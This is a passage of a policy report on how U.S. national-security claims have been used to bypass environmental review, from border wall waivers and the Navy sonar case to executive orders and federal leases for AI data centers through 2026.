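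The secretary needs no application, hearing or study to issue a waiver, which takes effect when the *Federal Register* publishes it. In April 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff waived more than 30 federal laws, including the Clean Water Act and a law protecting Native American graves, for about 470 miles of border. His notices also set aside state and local rules on the same subjects.

Opponents of the waivers can sue only over violations of the Constitution. They have 60 days to file and can appeal only to the Supreme Court, as with the Alaska pipeline. Trial judges have rejected the argument that Congress gave away its lawmaking power, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to hear it. In a 2018 case described by the Congressional Research Service, one judge agreed to consider whether the waivers went against "clear and mandatory" language in the statute, then ruled for the government.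 A judge in Washington, DC, held in 2019 that courts could not hear even that claim.

By about 2011 the government had built some 650 miles of barrier, and it added or replaced about 450 miles during President Trump's first term. The waivers eliminated delays from environmental review, but the government still had to buy land. Much of the border in Texas is private, so the government spent years in court with landowners over title and price. Construction also caused damage that a review might have prevented. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2023 that blasting had harmed Monument Hill in Arizona, a site important to the Tohono O'odham people.

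Administrations of both parties have used the waiver power. In October 2023, the Biden administration waived 26 laws to build a stretch of barrier in Starr County, Texas. It said it had to spend the money Congress had appropriated for the barrier.

### Navy sonar and the Winter decision

A security claim can also succeed where no exemption applies, because a judge who finds a likely NEPA violation does not have to stop the project. The leading case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the Supreme Court decided in November 2008.

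The Navy had planned 14 training exercises off southern California with a type of sonar that can detect quiet submarines. It wrote a short environmental assessment and concluded that it did not need a full impact statement. The assessment predicted that the exercises would disturb marine mammals about 170,000 times and injure them 564 times. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. A trial judge let the exercises go ahead on several conditions. The Navy objected to two of them, which required ships to turn off the sonar if a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce its power in water conditions that carry sound unusually far.

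The administration tried to avoid the injunction by invoking two exceptions. President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from the Coastal Zone Management Act under that law's "paramount interest" clause. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw NEPA, declared "emergency circumstances" under its regulations, which remained in force until 2025. An appeals court doubted that the facts amounted to an emergency, since the Navy had long known about both the exercises and NEPA, and it kept the two conditions.

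The Supreme Court removed both conditions without deciding whether the emergency was real or whether the Navy had broken the law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff seeking an injunction before a case ends must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The judge must then weigh that harm against any harm the injunction would do to the other side and the public interest. Senior officers had testified that the conditions would spoil realistic training, and the Court deferred to them. Roberts concluded that the Navy's need outweighed the harm to whales, even if that harm was certain.

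Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the ruling defeated NEPA's purpose, because a study is of little use once the action is over. The Navy finished its full impact statement only in early 2009, as the exercises were ending.

*Winter* would help the government in a lawsuit over a data center, but perhaps less than it helped the Navy. The court relied on sworn statements from officers about a specific military task they had done many times. A developer's claim that AI matters to the country is much vaguer. The comparison would be closer if the Defense Department testified that it needed a particular campus by a particular date. Waiting to rule would also have different effects in the two cases, because the Navy's exercises would end within months, while a half-built data center becomes harder to stop with every month of work.

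### Chip plants

The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act offered subsidies to companies that make semiconductors in the United States. Most of the plants stood on private land and had limited dealings with federal agencies, but the subsidies could trigger a NEPA review. Industry groups complained that the review could take years, according to Construction Dive, and supporters of an exemption cited competition with China.

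The *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), which President Joe Biden signed on October 2, 2024, narrows NEPA's definition of a "major Federal action" so that it no longer includes subsidies for certain plants. TechSpot lists three ways to qualify:

- The company starts construction by December 31, 2024.
- The federal help comes only as a loan or loan guarantee.
- Federal money covers no more than 10 percent of the project's cost.

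When a subsidized plant still needs an environmental review, the Commerce Department leads it and can reuse earlier federal, state or tribal studies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. enacts law to exempt select fabs from environmental reviews*. Semafor reported that some Democrats opposed the law because they thought it would weaken efforts on climate change.

When federal agencies have no duty to study a plant under NEPA, opponents have no study to challenge under that law. But the exemption left air permits, water permits and state reviews in place, and these can matter a great deal. The memory-chip maker Micron planned a campus near Syracuse, New York, that would fill wetlands and needed a state environmental study. Micron did not break ground until January 2026.

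The exemption probably led to little construction by itself. Any plant that met the first condition was under way within three months of the signing, so the law mainly protected companies from having to stop work or being sued over their subsidies. It also could not create demand for chips. Intel, one of the companies expected to benefit, announced in early 2025 that its first Ohio factory would open in 2030 or 2031, years later than planned, citing its finances and the market.

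### The Endangered Species Act and the Gulf

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or approve anything likely to jeopardize a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied it to a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then set up the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can permit an action that may lead to extinction. The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it in a spending bill in 1979.

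The Endangered Species Committee has six federal officials and one member from each affected state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). It can normally vote on an exemption only after wildlife agencies finish their own review. The committee must then find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action and that it matters to the region or the nation. It must also order measures to limit the damage. It had granted only two exemptions in this way, in 1979 and 1992.

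Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act requires the Endangered Species Committee to exempt "any agency action" if the secretary of defense finds this necessary "for reasons of national security". The act does not define national security or set a time limit.

No secretary had used section 7(j) until March 13, 2026, when Pete Hegseth asked for an exemption covering oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee met on March 31 and unanimously approved the exemption. The meeting took 17 minutes, according to NRDC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and a lease can last 40 years. The species at risk include the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. Federal scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 were left.

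Hegseth's argument was about lawsuits more than oil supply. He acknowledged that production was not about to stop, but wrote that it was necessary to "eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting to see if it materializes". Vacatur here means a court's cancellation of the wildlife agencies' approvals. The threat had some basis, since a Maryland judge had canceled an earlier approval in 2024, but she delayed the effect until a replacement was ready, and drilling continued without a gap. *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, points out that Hegseth cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit for his claim that uncertainty disrupts long-term planning.

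*Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the committee's order in the Federal Register, maintains that none of the usual findings apply once the secretary has made his own. It also says that existing protections, such as steps to keep ships from striking whales, will continue. The Harvard program doubts that anyone could enforce these protections under the act if its requirements no longer apply.

Three lawsuits in Washington, DC, challenge the exemption. The Justice Department argues that only a federal appeals court can hear them, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). The order names two appeals courts that cover the Gulf coast. NRDC replies that the appeals-court requirement applies only to exemptions that went through the full process, which the committee skipped. The statute is unclear on this. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's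 *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum* showed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss the earliest case as of late October 2026.

The exemption has already had one of the effects Hegseth wanted. In June the Maryland court dismissed a lawsuit against the 2025 approval as moot, according to Farah's *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (2026). But the exemption excuses the agencies from only one law, and environmental groups sued under another, NEPA, in November 2026 over the latest Gulf lease sale, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026). There is no good evidence yet that the exemption has increased production.

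Section 7(j) covers "any agency action", not just actions involving oil. That would include a federal lease or a wetlands permit for a data center on a site where a listed species lives. NRDC says Trump has told the committee to meet every quarter, so more requests may follow.

### A vote by Congress or a finding by an official

When Congress exempted the Alaska pipeline, its members knew the route, had a finished impact statement and had to defend their votes at the next election. For chip plants, Congress did not name each project but defined which plants qualified, and one way to qualify was open only to plants started by a set date. The members who wrote section 7(j) in 1978 could not have known that a defense secretary would use it 48 years later for an entire offshore industry. The border waiver falls somewhere in between, because Congress chose the type of project but let one official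 decide where and when to build and which laws to waive.

An exception passed by Congress can leave less access to the courts than one granted by the executive. The pipeline law blocked more lawsuits than anything the Navy obtained in *Winter*, where judges at three levels examined the harm to whales in detail. The two kinds of exception differ more in how far they can spread. The pipeline exemption covered one project, and extending it to another would have taken another vote. An official with a standing power can use it again the next month, and Congress can revoke that power only by passing a law that survives a veto. A president who declares an exception that no statute provides is in as weak a legal position as Truman was in the steel case.

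The usual argument for leaving the decision to an official is that Congress is slow and threats can be secret. Congress was slow to pass the chip bill, which took about 15 months from introduction to signature, and by then many of the plants were already under construction. But it settled the pipeline dispute nine months after the appeals court's ruling, a short time for a project that took three more years to build. The secrecy argument is stronger for a submarine exercise than for a commercial data center whose owner advertises its capacity to customers.

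By the end of 2024, Congress had passed no comparable exemption for AI data centers. A president who wanted to fast-track them would have to use emergency clauses and agency powers that Congress had written for other purposes.

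## AI computing enters presidential security orders, January to July 2025

Between January and July 2025, two presidents signed three executive orders that tied AI computing, or the electricity it uses, to national security. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, six days before he left office. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14156 on January 20, his first day back in office, and Executive Order 14318 on July 23. Both administrations wanted large AI data centers built quickly in the United States, but Biden asked developers for far more in return than Trump did.

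### The case for building at home

The security case begins with military use. Retired Air Force general David Deptula argues in *Blocking the construction of data centers is a national security risk* that nearly every military function depends on storing and processing data, and that a country unable to do this will not deter an equally strong opponent. The armed forces also rely on commercial AI. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, worrying that AI software might go down or refuse a request during a war.

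*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that nobody can stockpile AI like fuel or ammunition, because it works only while the computers behind it are running. It adds that a military relying on computers abroad could lose access in a crisis.

Competition with China is the main reason for fast-tracking AI data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025 and China had 14 percent. China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. It generated a third as much power as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. If its chip makers catch up, China could add computing quickly while American companies are still waiting for power lines.

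Supporters also worry about theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model for far less than it cost to develop. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that theft is less likely to succeed in the United States, where intelligence agencies can help protect a site and respond to attacks.

Location also determines whose law applies. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a foreign government may be able to force a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that even close allies have their own interests. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data center on its own territory much more easily than one abroad.

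These are reasons to build in the United States, but they do not by themselves justify skipping ordinary review. The argument for speed is that slow approvals at home could push valuable computing abroad. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. Companies therefore tend to build where they can get power soonest.

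The same model's estimates make the American position look less like an emergency. The typical time from project approval to first operation is 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Of the ten countries in the study, only the Emirates were faster than the United States, and that was before the 2026 war in the region. But the estimates leave out early planning and land permits, so they understate the full wait.

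### Objections and replies

Much of the security case applies to only a few data centers. Gradient Flow's *The AI Data Center Backlash Has a Blind Spot* accepts that some computing should stay under US law, but suggests that only a small number of sites may resemble defense infrastructure. Supporters can reply that a commercial campus can matter to defense without a military contract, because the armed forces use models that companies develop for everyone. That is a good argument for a site that trains a leading model, but a poor one for a campus used mostly to process consumers' questions. Brookings finds that such everyday use appears to take a growing share of computing.

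Critics also distrust the people making the argument. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* contends that talk of a race with China shields companies from regulation. Industry used the race argument to oppose a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust bills, and OpenAI has argued that letting AI developers train on copyrighted work is a security imperative. By 2026, the argument was also being used in local disputes. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), industry groups blamed China for what they believed were bot-driven messages against data centers, and opponents replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman. The companies' interest is a reason to ask for evidence about each project, though it does not make the security case wrong.

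Allied countries could host some of the computing. Shah and Feldman propose secure data center hubs abroad, which would give allies an alternative to Chinese providers, and the think tank CNAS (2025) called for similar partnerships. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who make much of the case for domestic computing, also think the United States cannot build enough alone. They point to Canada's hydropower, northern Europe's cool climate and Australia's sun. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so even he did not treat a domestic location as essential.

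The objection to foreign sites is that host countries gain leverage, which would be hard to escape once the data centers are built. Brookings proposes deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries. Under that approach, a company might keep its most valuable model weights at home and serve ordinary customers from abroad.

Large data centers are also targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks strengthened the case against building in the Gulf, but distance protects American sites from only some threats. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) cites warnings from US agencies that foreign state hackers are already positioning themselves inside critical infrastructure networks. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contact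 with data center owners about physical and digital threats.

Damage from an attack on the power supply could be hard to repair. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) finds that delivery times for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, have grown from under a year to more than four years. Spreading computing over many sites would limit the damage from any one attack but give attackers more targets.

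Building fast can make a data center less secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national AI project built with today's supply chain could contain Chinese components capable of sabotage or surveillance. Moving production to the United States would take years. The report expects hard trade-offs but does not conclude that construction should wait.

Competition makes the security problem worse, according to IFP, because a company that spends enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers may fall behind its rivals. IFP proposes that the government offer companies faster permits and easier access to power in exchange for commitments to strong security. This works only if the government denies these benefits to companies that refuse.

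### The three orders side by side

The orders differ most in what they required of developers.

| | 14141 (Biden, January 14) | 14156 (Trump, January 20) | 14318 (Trump, July 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Advanced AI data centers, mainly on federal land | Energy and critical minerals | AI data centers above 100 megawatts and their suppliers |
| Mention of AI | Throughout | None by name | Throughout |
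| Federal land | At least three sites each from Defense and Energy, if possible | Faster leasing for energy | Sites from Interior, Energy and Defense |
| Power sources favored | New clean power, matched to use by the hour | Oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower, geothermal, biofuels | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other plants that run on demand |
| Money | Developers pay their own costs; agencies look for usable loan programs | Agencies may recommend the Defense Production Act | Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
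| Environmental review | One broad study, then shorter site reviews | Emergency procedures | More categorical exclusions; less review of federal aid |
| Security duties for developers | Technical standards and limits on investors | None | None specified |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None | None |

### Biden's offer of land with conditions

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the text of Order 14141 in the Federal Register, gives military and economic reasons for building AI infrastructure in the United States. The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) calls this "a national security imperative".

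The Defense and Energy departments had until February 28, 2025, to look for sites. Companies could then compete to lease them for "frontier" data centers, meaning ones that could develop models about as good as the best available. The departments were to announce the winners by June 30, and agencies were to try to issue the construction permits by the end of the year. Biden aimed to have the data centers fully operating by the end of 2027.

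Biden was fast-tracking data centers too. His order had the Defense Department prepare one environmental study of AI data centers in general, so that the review of each site could build on it. The order set a target of about three and a half months for finishing the study. It also steered the departments toward land away from protected waters and places with persistently bad air. Reviews of such sites can be shorter because there is less harm to study.

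The electricity condition was the most demanding. By the time a data center opened, its owners had to have secured enough new clean power to meet its needs in every hour. The hypothetical 300-megawatt campus would need 300 megawatts of new supply even at 3 a.m. in January, so solar power that only matched its total use over a year would not be enough. Nuclear, geothermal or solar with large batteries could meet the rule. The campus's gas turbines could meet it only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

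Tenants would also pay market rent and the costs of environmental review, new transmission and eventual removal of the buildings. These terms protected taxpayers and other electricity customers but made the land more expensive for tenants.

Order 14141 asked for lease terms on security as well:

- Tenants would follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights.
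- They would report their investors, and the government could have them limit the role of anyone it considered a security risk.
- They would give the government access to models developed on the site for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's.
- They would buy some advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips for use.

Under a separate term on model evaluation, the owner or operator would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, to study the security risks of models developed, run or stored at the site. The clause set no minimum score and did not provide for stopping a model that did badly. The departments could have written stricter terms into a lease and so used the land to restrain AI development as well as speed it up, but the order itself required cooperation only as far as existing law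 allowed.

IFP and most environmental groups criticized the order for opposite reasons. IFP argued that the clean power rule would put American sites at a disadvantage, because gas turbines had to supply much of the power in the near term. It also found the security terms too weak to stop sophisticated theft and the plan for faster permits incomplete. The objection to the clean power rule has some force, since new nuclear and geothermal plants would have struggled to open by 2027. But gas would not have been quick for everyone either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, had sold out through 2028.

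Biden left most of the work to Trump, who took office less than six weeks before the first deadline. Trump soon repealed Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, one source of the security guidelines tenants would have to follow.

### An energy emergency without wind or solar

In Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), Trump found that the country's energy supply was "far too inadequate" and blamed the Biden administration. He called high prices an active threat to Americans, especially those on low incomes, and asserted that hostile foreign actors had attacked energy facilities and exploited the country's reliance on foreign supplies. He said the problem was worst in the Northeast and on the West Coast because of "dangerous State and local policies".

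The order gives no figures for any of this and does not state when the emergency would end. The law requires neither, but the claim is hard to test without them. The order refers to data centers only indirectly, in the phrase about powering "the next generation of technology".

Trump ordered agencies to use every lawful emergency power to speed up energy projects. They had to look for projects that could use emergency procedures for wetlands permits and endangered species, and report on their progress every 30 days. If an agency thought it needed to take private land or use the Defense Production Act, it had to send the president a recommendation through the national security adviser. The Defense Department had 60 days to assess whether it could get enough fuel and electricity for its operations. Several states later sued over how agencies used the order.

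The definition of energy determined which projects could benefit. It covers crude oil, natural gas, petroleum products, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, but not wind, solar or batteries. For the hypothetical campus, a gas pipeline and the turbines would count as energy projects. The data center itself would not, and neither would a solar farm with storage, even if it could supply the same power sooner.

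Trump's complaint about an "intermittent" supply is a partial defense of this choice, since data centers run day and night and solar panels produce no power after dark. But batteries can store solar power for use at night, and the order leaves them out too. The definition fits a preference for particular fuels better than a general shortage of electricity. As Kranz notes, other orders Trump signed that day and in the following months also emphasized mining and drilling.

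For six months, Orders 14141 and 14156 were both in force. Under Order 14141, developers on federal land were supposed to use clean power, while the energy emergency declared in Order 14156 favored mainly fossil fuels. Nuclear, geothermal and hydropower projects fit both orders.

### Order 14318 and its "Qualifying Projects"

Trump ended the overlap on July 23, 2025, by revoking Order 14141 with Order 14318. The White House published its AI Action Plan the same day. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan listed more than 90 federal actions, and building AI infrastructure was one of its main themes. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the plan declared data center construction a national security imperative, the same phrase the Biden White House had used in January.

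The Federal Register published the order as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order put the commerce secretary in charge of financial support for Qualifying Projects. This support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Agencies also had to search their existing programs for money that might help.

The order then tried to keep that money from triggering environmental review. Congress had already amended NEPA in 2023 to exclude federal aid when an agency has too little control over how the recipient uses it. Order 14318 directed agencies to presume they lacked enough control if federal aid covered less than half of a project's cost. A $10 billion campus with $4.9 billion in federal grants could therefore avoid a NEPA study of the funding. When Congress exempted some subsidized chip plants from NEPA review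 in 2024, one way to qualify was to have federal money cover no more than 10 percent of the cost. Courts interpret statutes for themselves, so a judge could reject Trump's presumption. A federal lease or wetlands permit for the same campus could still require a study.

Agencies had ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that might help Qualifying Projects, and the White House environmental office was to coordinate new ones. The Environmental Protection Agency was to rewrite air, water and waste rules that affected these projects, including projects on private land. Wildlife agencies were to hold one consultation covering the next ten years of common construction work, instead of a new one for each site. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own general permit for work in wetlands and rivers.

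Under one provision, a federal permitting council could post Qualifying Projects and their review schedules on a public website. Residents as well as developers could then follow a federal decision.

The order directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer suitable sites after consulting industry. The Defense Department could competitively lease land on military bases to support its own "energy, workforce, and mission needs". None of these directions included Biden's terms on clean power, model weights or evaluation.

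Most of the benefits depend on the definition of a Qualifying Project. The order first defines a Data Center Project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. Such a project, or one that makes or supplies its components, qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- **Money:** the sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as judged by the commerce secretary.
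- **Load:** the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
- **Security:** the project "protects national security".
- **Designation:** the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it as a Qualifying Project.

Every data center covered by the order, including the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus, passes the load test because of the same electric load that made it a Data Center Project. Its owner does not have to show that the armed forces will use it or that it will hold and protect sensitive models. A campus that generates videos for advertisers qualifies on the same terms as one that trains models for intelligence agencies.

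A campus with its own turbines arguably adds no load to the grid and so fails the load test, but it would still pass the money test. IFP estimates that building a data center with an earlier generation of chips costs about $45,000 per chip, and reports that 25,000 chips drew about 30 megawatts when OpenAI trained GPT-4. At those rates, a 100-megawatt site would hold some 83,000 chips and cost more than $3.5 billion, seven times the threshold. The estimate mixes two generations of chips, but it is far enough above the threshold that the error doesn't change the result.

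The security test can matter for suppliers. A transformer factory that costs $80 million and draws 10 megawatts would be too small to meet the spending and electric load tests, so it would qualify only if it protected national security or received a designation. The order does not define what protects national security or name an official to decide whether a project does.

A small military site could fare worse than a large commercial one. A 40-megawatt data center that analyzed satellite images for the armed forces would be too small to count as a Data Center Project, whatever its value to defense. It could benefit only if officials treated it as part of the supply chain for larger sites.

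A simple threshold gives officials no way to put the data centers that matter most to defense first, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Officials can check a data center's load quickly, while judging its military value could take months and involve classified information. The order also cites economic prosperity and scientific leadership as goals, which a commercial campus may serve. If total computing capacity matters to national power, as Deptula believes, each large site contributes something. These arguments support fast-tracking every large AI data center.

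Some federal oversight of data center security remained after Biden's order was revoked. WilmerHale lists foreign investment reviews, export controls on chips and Justice Department rules on sensitive data among the requirements developers still face. According to Brookings' *The future of data centers*, the AI Action Plan also directed the Defense Department and a standards agency to write technical standards for high-security data centers, but these were for government use. A commercial campus could qualify under Order 14318 without meeting them, although an agency leasing land to the campus could make security a condition of the lease.

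## Federal permits and federal land for data centers since 2025

Agencies began using the energy emergency to speed up permits three months after Trump declared it. On April 23, 2025, the Interior Department offered energy companies a faster environmental review, promising to cut a process of several years to 28 days at most (Department of the Interior, 2025).

### Reviews in 14 and 28 days

Interior's faster procedures are available for projects to find, lease, produce, move, refine or generate energy from the sources named in the emergency declaration, which do not include wind or solar. A company must already have an application on file and must request the procedures in writing, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

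If a project seems unlikely to do significant harm, Interior aims to publish a finished environmental assessment within about 14 days. The public cannot comment, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. For a more harmful project, officials have about 28 days to finish an impact statement and can decide whether to take comments. E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month* puts the comment period for these projects at about 10 days, compared with the usual 45.

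Kranz describes three projects that Interior approved this way in 2025. Interior approved the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing the fast review. Officials published no draft and gave Native American tribes one week to comment. The tribes raised concerns about contaminated water and the emergency procedures themselves. The assessment lists these concerns but does not explain whether Interior addressed them. In July, Interior let a second Utah site, where waxy crude oil is moved from trucks to trains, expand from 20,000 barrels a day to 100,000. It published the assessment and the decision on the same day, though the assessment described talks with tribes as "ongoing". For the third project, the Wyoming coal mine expansion, officials wrote an impact statement in 28 days.

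These cases show that Interior can meet its deadlines, at least for mines and oil terminals whose owners had already planned the work. A data center would not count as an energy project, so the hypothetical AI campus could use the fast review only for something like a gas pipeline across Interior's land. The federal sites where data center plans have advanced furthest belong to the Energy Department and the Army, not Interior.

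On May 9, 2025, a group of states sued in federal court in Washington State over how agencies were using the emergency declaration. They argued that Trump had told agencies to use emergency powers in situations those powers do not cover. They did not ask the court to strike down the declaration itself, perhaps because of the 2020 ruling on the border emergency. More than a year later, the court had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss.

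The states got some indirect help in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency economic law Trump had cited for his worldwide tariffs did not authorize tariffs. The justices looked at what the statute allowed, and the states want courts to do the same with the laws on wetlands and endangered species. But delay favors the companies, because a ruling against the procedures would come too late to prevent construction at Velvet-Wood, which began less than six months after the project's approval.

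### Seven County

Five weeks after Interior's announcement, the Supreme Court limited environmental lawsuits much more broadly, in a case with no security claim. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025, concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and environmental groups sued, and in 2023 an appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the pollution from refining the oil elsewhere.

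The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges should give agencies substantial deference on what a NEPA study covers and how much detail it contains. The board did not have to study drilling or refining, because those were separate projects that it did not regulate. Kavanaugh added that a flawed study does not justify canceling an approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result for a narrower reason, that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what customers would do with the oil.

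If the hypothetical campus stood on leased federal land, the agency would still have to study the exhaust from its turbines, but probably not the gas wells that supplied them. It is less clear whether the agency would have to study a power plant that another company built next door mainly for the campus. Under the ruling, judges should defer to the agency's choice about which effects to study.

After *Seven County*, an agency can expect courts to defer to its environmental study without a security claim like the Navy's in *Winter*, even for an ordinary project such as a warehouse. A developer may therefore be safer in court with an ordinary completed study than with a 14-day emergency review, because the agency does not have to prove there was an emergency. Agencies must still act reasonably and explain their decisions, and an assessment that lists objections without answering them is a weak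 explanation.

### Carrying out the July 2025 order

Executive Order 14318 gave agencies many tasks related to large data centers and their suppliers. The most useful changes so far have been to ordinary permit programs, and they also apply to other kinds of construction.

Agencies can use their existing categorical exclusions, create new ones or, since 2023, borrow one another's. In February 2026 the Energy Department created an exclusion for some advanced nuclear reactors, which could one day power data centers. An exclusion does not apply if an agency finds extraordinary circumstances, which could include contaminated land at former weapons sites.

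The order's presumption about federal aid below half of a project's cost has little effect on the federal sites described below, because private investors are supposed to pay for those projects and the lease itself requires review.

The federal permitting dashboard, the public website for tracking Qualifying Projects, belongs to FAST-41, a program named after the part of a 2015 transportation law that created it. Qualifying Projects can appear there as "transparency projects". DWT's *Watt's Next?* explains that a developer can then seek "covered project" status, which brings a more closely managed schedule. Covered status also cuts the time limit for most lawsuits over federal approvals from six years to two, but neither status removes any permit requirement.

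**Air permits.** The Clean Air Act bans building a large source of air pollution without a permit, and for decades the EPA applied that ban to most permanent work on the site. In September 2025 guidance about a chip plant in Arizona, the EPA read the ban more narrowly. Under this reading, a data center developer could put up the computer halls while the permit for its on-site turbines was pending, but could not pour the turbines' foundations. The EPA announced that it would write this reading into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to drop. Until then, state agencies can keep stricter rules. The change could save months, but an air agency may have to decide on a permit for a half-built campus.

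In January 2026, the Army Corps of Engineers named data centers in its existing general wetlands permit for commercial buildings, rather than creating a separate permit for them. The final rule took effect in March. The permit covers projects that destroy up to half an acre of wetland, so a data center campus with a small wetland might qualify. The change has little practical effect because the permit already covered commercial buildings.

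The order also directed the EPA to find old industrial and hazardous waste sites for data centers. The Energy Department was already considering its own contaminated land.

### Energy Department sites

In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 possible sites for data centers. That July it picked four to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In July 2026 it announced developers for two of the four, Paducah and Savannah River.

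Paducah is the largest of these projects with published figures. The Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and chose the investment firm Brookfield to build and run the campus. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the campus at 1,800 megawatts, six times the size of the hypothetical one. At full power all year, Paducah would use nearly 16 terawatt-hours, about 8 percent of what all US data centers used in 2024. NextEra Energy plans to build 2,000 megawatts of gas plants and up to 2,600 megawatts of batteries nearby. The whole project would cost more than $100 billion, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031.

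The land used to hold a uranium enrichment plant. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the department expects to finish cleaning up the roughly 3,550-acre site in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion. The work includes treating a large plume of polluted groundwater. If both schedules hold, the data center will run for more than 30 years during the cleanup. This may be a good use of land that few others want, but the lease will have to specify who pays if construction disturbs old waste.

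The engineering contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease at Savannah River for a 1,000-megawatt data center with 2,000 megawatts of its own generation. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) says the lease would be phased and the campus would start on natural gas and later move to advanced nuclear power.

In October 2025, the Department of Energy offered two parcels at Oak Ridge for data centers, one of 95 acres and one of 150. The larger included part of a national historical park on the site of a wartime uranium plant. The department received proposals by the December deadline, but Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that a spokesman said in August 2026 that it was turning them down for now. The only reason he gave was that the department wanted to concentrate on signing leases at two other former uranium plants,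 Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The department had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

Trump dropped Biden's conditions on clean power and security, but his Energy Department did not choose developers until 2026. Biden had wanted them chosen by June 2025.

### Army and Air Force bases

A federal law, 10 U.S.C. 2667, lets the armed forces lease out land they are not using. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force must find that a lease will promote national defense or be in the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. The law covers all kinds of tenants, so a base commander can bring in a data center without an energy emergency.

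The Army chose its first data center developers in March 2026. According to Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*, the investment firm Carlyle would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company backed by the investment firm KKR, would build on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion. Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases will run for 50 years.

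| Site | Developer | Planned size | Land | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
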